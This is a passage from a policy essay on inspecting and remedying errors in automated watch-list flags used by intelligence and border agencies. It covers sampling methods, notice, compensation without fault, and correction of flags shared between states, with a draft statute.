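| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an inspector checks a sample of 59 files and finds no mistakes, an error rate of 5% or more is unlikely, but a rate of 2% could easily go undetected. The inspector must choose the sample, because the agency could pick its best files. Inspectors should also reach their own conclusion before seeing the reviewer's.

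An inspector can find a wrongful approval with far fewer files by sampling only the approved flags rather than the whole log. In the earlier invented example, reviewers wrongly approved 1% of the false flags, which let through about 100 innocent people along with the 90 suspects. Those 100 are about 1% of all the decisions, so an inspector who sampled the whole log would need about 299 files for a 95% chance of including one. But they are more than half of the 190 approvals, so a sample of four approved files would give about the same chance. The inspector could also read all 190 in 95 hours, at half an hour each.

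Wrong refusals are much harder to find. If the reviewers had dismissed nine of the 90 real suspects, those nine would be among about 9,900 refusals. An inspector would have to reopen about 2,800 refusals to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the nine.

Planted test flags like those described earlier can reveal both kinds of mistake. Some fictional travellers would match a watch-list entry only by phone number, and others would really be the person listed. The inspector, not the agency, should choose the cases and their timing, since a manager might warn the staff. Testing individual analysts this way is slow. If an analyst reviews 16 flags a day and one in 20 is planted, seeing 59 test cases would take about 74 working days.

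Planted cases also test only for mistakes the inspector has thought of. They would not have revealed GCHQ's problem, because nobody knew the application behaved unusually. The agency would have had a better chance of noticing it by recording the outcome of every stop and looking for groups of people whose stops found nothing.

Approval rates are hard to interpret. IPCO's judges refused 13 of roughly 7,200 applications in 2024, an approval rate of 99.8%. This could mean that the judges approve almost anything, or that agencies have learned what they will accept. The rate also leaves out the 93 cases in which the judges asked for more information, after which most applicants supplied enough or revised their request.

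An inspector can learn more by comparing approval rates. If the system assigns flags to analysts at random and one analyst approves 40% while colleagues approve 5%, the inspector should find out why. The inspector should also look for the reason behind a sudden rise in approvals after a manager sets a new target, or a higher approval rate for one ethnic group. These patterns can help the inspector choose which files to open, but the inspector can only tell from the files themselves whether the approvals were wrong.

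### Remedies for people who cannot see the evidence

Inspection gives Nadia no remedy for the flight she has already missed. There are four main ways to give her one, and a statute can combine them.

Under delayed notice, the agency tells people they were flagged once doing so would no longer damage an investigation. The German law on intelligence interception requires an agency to get an independent commission's consent to postpone notice beyond 12 months, so the agency has to justify the delay.

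British law is much narrower. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner informs people of an error only if it caused them significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. In 2024, the commissioner's office (IPCO) investigated nine potentially serious errors involving communications data, in which police had gone to the wrong address while trying to help someone in danger. It decided that none was serious enough to notify anyone. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reports that four errors met the definition of serious in 2025.

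A rule for AI flags should require notice to anyone whom officers search, detain or bar from travelling because of a flag that proves wrong. It need not require notice to the thousands of people whose flags an analyst dismissed before anyone acted on them.

In closed proceedings, a court hears the secret evidence without the claimant, and a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, challenges it on the claimant's behalf. In Britain, advocates who have seen the evidence generally cannot discuss the case with the claimant without permission, so Nadia's advocate might never learn that she got her number only last month. In A. and Others v. the United Kingdom (2009), a case about detention, the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. A drafter should apply the same minimum to flags that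 lead to detention or a travel ban.

Closed hearings also depend on the agency telling the truth. ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* reports that MI5 misled three courts about whether it had disclosed an informant's role to a journalist. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, MI5's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry. The special advocate should therefore receive the log directly from the supervisor, who can confirm that nobody has altered it.

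Anyone who suspects they have been flagged can ask an ombudsperson, an independent official, to examine the files and order a correction. The person doesn't have to prove anything, but the reply may say only that the ombudsperson has looked into it. Organisations should be able to complain too, since they may spot a problem that no individual can. In 2022, after investigating a complaint from Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD complaints department ordered the services to destroy the bulk datasets at issue.

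**Compensation without proof of fault.** The claimant need only show that officers acted on a wrong flag, not that anyone was careless. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem with the application, so the people officers stopped might well lose a negligence claim. Article 9(5) of the ICCPR guarantees compensation for unlawful detention, but this may not help if the officers honestly followed a lawful procedure.

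Paying compensation without proof of fault also gives the agency a reason to improve. At £500 for each wrongful detention, an agency that cut its mistakes from 1,000 a year to 100 would save £450,000 a year. The money should come from the agency's budget and should not count against the analyst, who might otherwise hide the mistake. Delayed notice and compensation are the most important pair of provisions to include in a statute, because people cannot claim compensation for a flag they never hear about.

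### The agencies' objections

Agencies fear that notice would reveal their sources and methods. A letter saying that Nadia's phone number matched a watch-list would reveal to the number's previous owner that the police were interested in him. The notice can leave out the match: "An automated system contributed to officers stopping you on 3 May. We have since established that you were not the person we were looking for and have corrected our records."

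A terrorist group could still learn something by sending several people through an airport and comparing who received letters. Varying the delay and limiting letters to confirmed mistakes would make this harder, though not impossible. Where the danger is real, the supervisor should be able to postpone notice for a year at a time and hold the compensation, with interest, until the agency can send the letter.

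Another objection is that every outside inspector is one more person who might leak. Agencies can reduce this risk by vetting inspectors and letting them read the most sensitive files only on agency premises. Oversight bodies can also publish reports without leaking secrets. CTIVD published its 2026 report on bulk data without a secret version or annex, and Leveson's report for 2024 needed no confidential supplement. Agencies also have security problems themselves. Martin reports that GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, discs and other storage devices, though the agency describes this as a record-keeping problem.

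If allies' conditions against disclosing shared intelligence applied to supervisors, an agency could prevent inspection of a whole system by adding foreign data to it. The statute should define the supervisor as part of the receiving state and require new sharing agreements to include this definition. Some allies may then share less intelligence, which is a reason to limit how many inspectors see what they send.

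### Flags shared between states

When one agency shares a flag with another, both should review it. The sender holds the original evidence, while the agency that acts on the flag can check the traveller's identity and decide whether domestic law permits the action.

Correction is harder, because a mistake can remain in a foreign database after the sender has fixed it. It can also fail within one country. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, describes the Helios border watch-list system, which went live in October 2024. Only the owner of the source data could correct an entry, and staff had no proper channel for telling the owner about mistakes. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record.

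In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. The Home Office did not introduce a temporary reporting system until a year later. By March 2026 officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The regulator issued a reprimand.

The border officer who discovers a mistake therefore needs the power to block the entry locally at once, even if only the entry's owner can correct it. The owner must then tell everyone who received the entry. In 2005, police at San Francisco airport arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student whom an FBI agent had put on the no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly. Nine years later, an American judge ordered a similar clean-up, requiring the government to trace the mistake through its watch-lists and correct it.

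Liability should begin with the state whose officers act, because the injured person can identify them and usually sue in its courts. But the state that supplied the intelligence may be more to blame. In 2002, US officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, in New York and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian inquiry found that Canada's federal police had given the Americans inaccurate information linking him to Islamic extremism, and that US officials had very likely relied on it. Canada paid him C$10.5 million. American courts dismissed his claim against US officials.

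International law holds a state responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act, but knowledge is hard to prove when the sender has merely been careless. A national statute can fill part of this gap:

> (1) An authority that sends a flag or watch-list entry abroad must review it first and record every recipient.
>
> (2) An authority that finds an error must immediately stop acting on the flag or entry and tell whoever supplied it. If the authority supplied the flag or entry to others, it must correct the error and tell every recipient within 24 hours.
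>
> (3) A person whom officers wrongly search, detain or refuse travel because of a shared flag or entry may claim compensation from the authority that acted. If a domestic authority sent the flag or entry abroad, the person may claim from that authority instead.

Subsection (3) would let someone like Arar sue the sender at home, without persuading a foreign court to hear the case. The statute cannot make a foreign agency correct its own list or repay the compensation, so the government has to put those duties into its sharing agreements. If a partner refuses to accept them, domestic officers can still use its flags as leads, but the authority that acts on them bears the full cost of any mistake.
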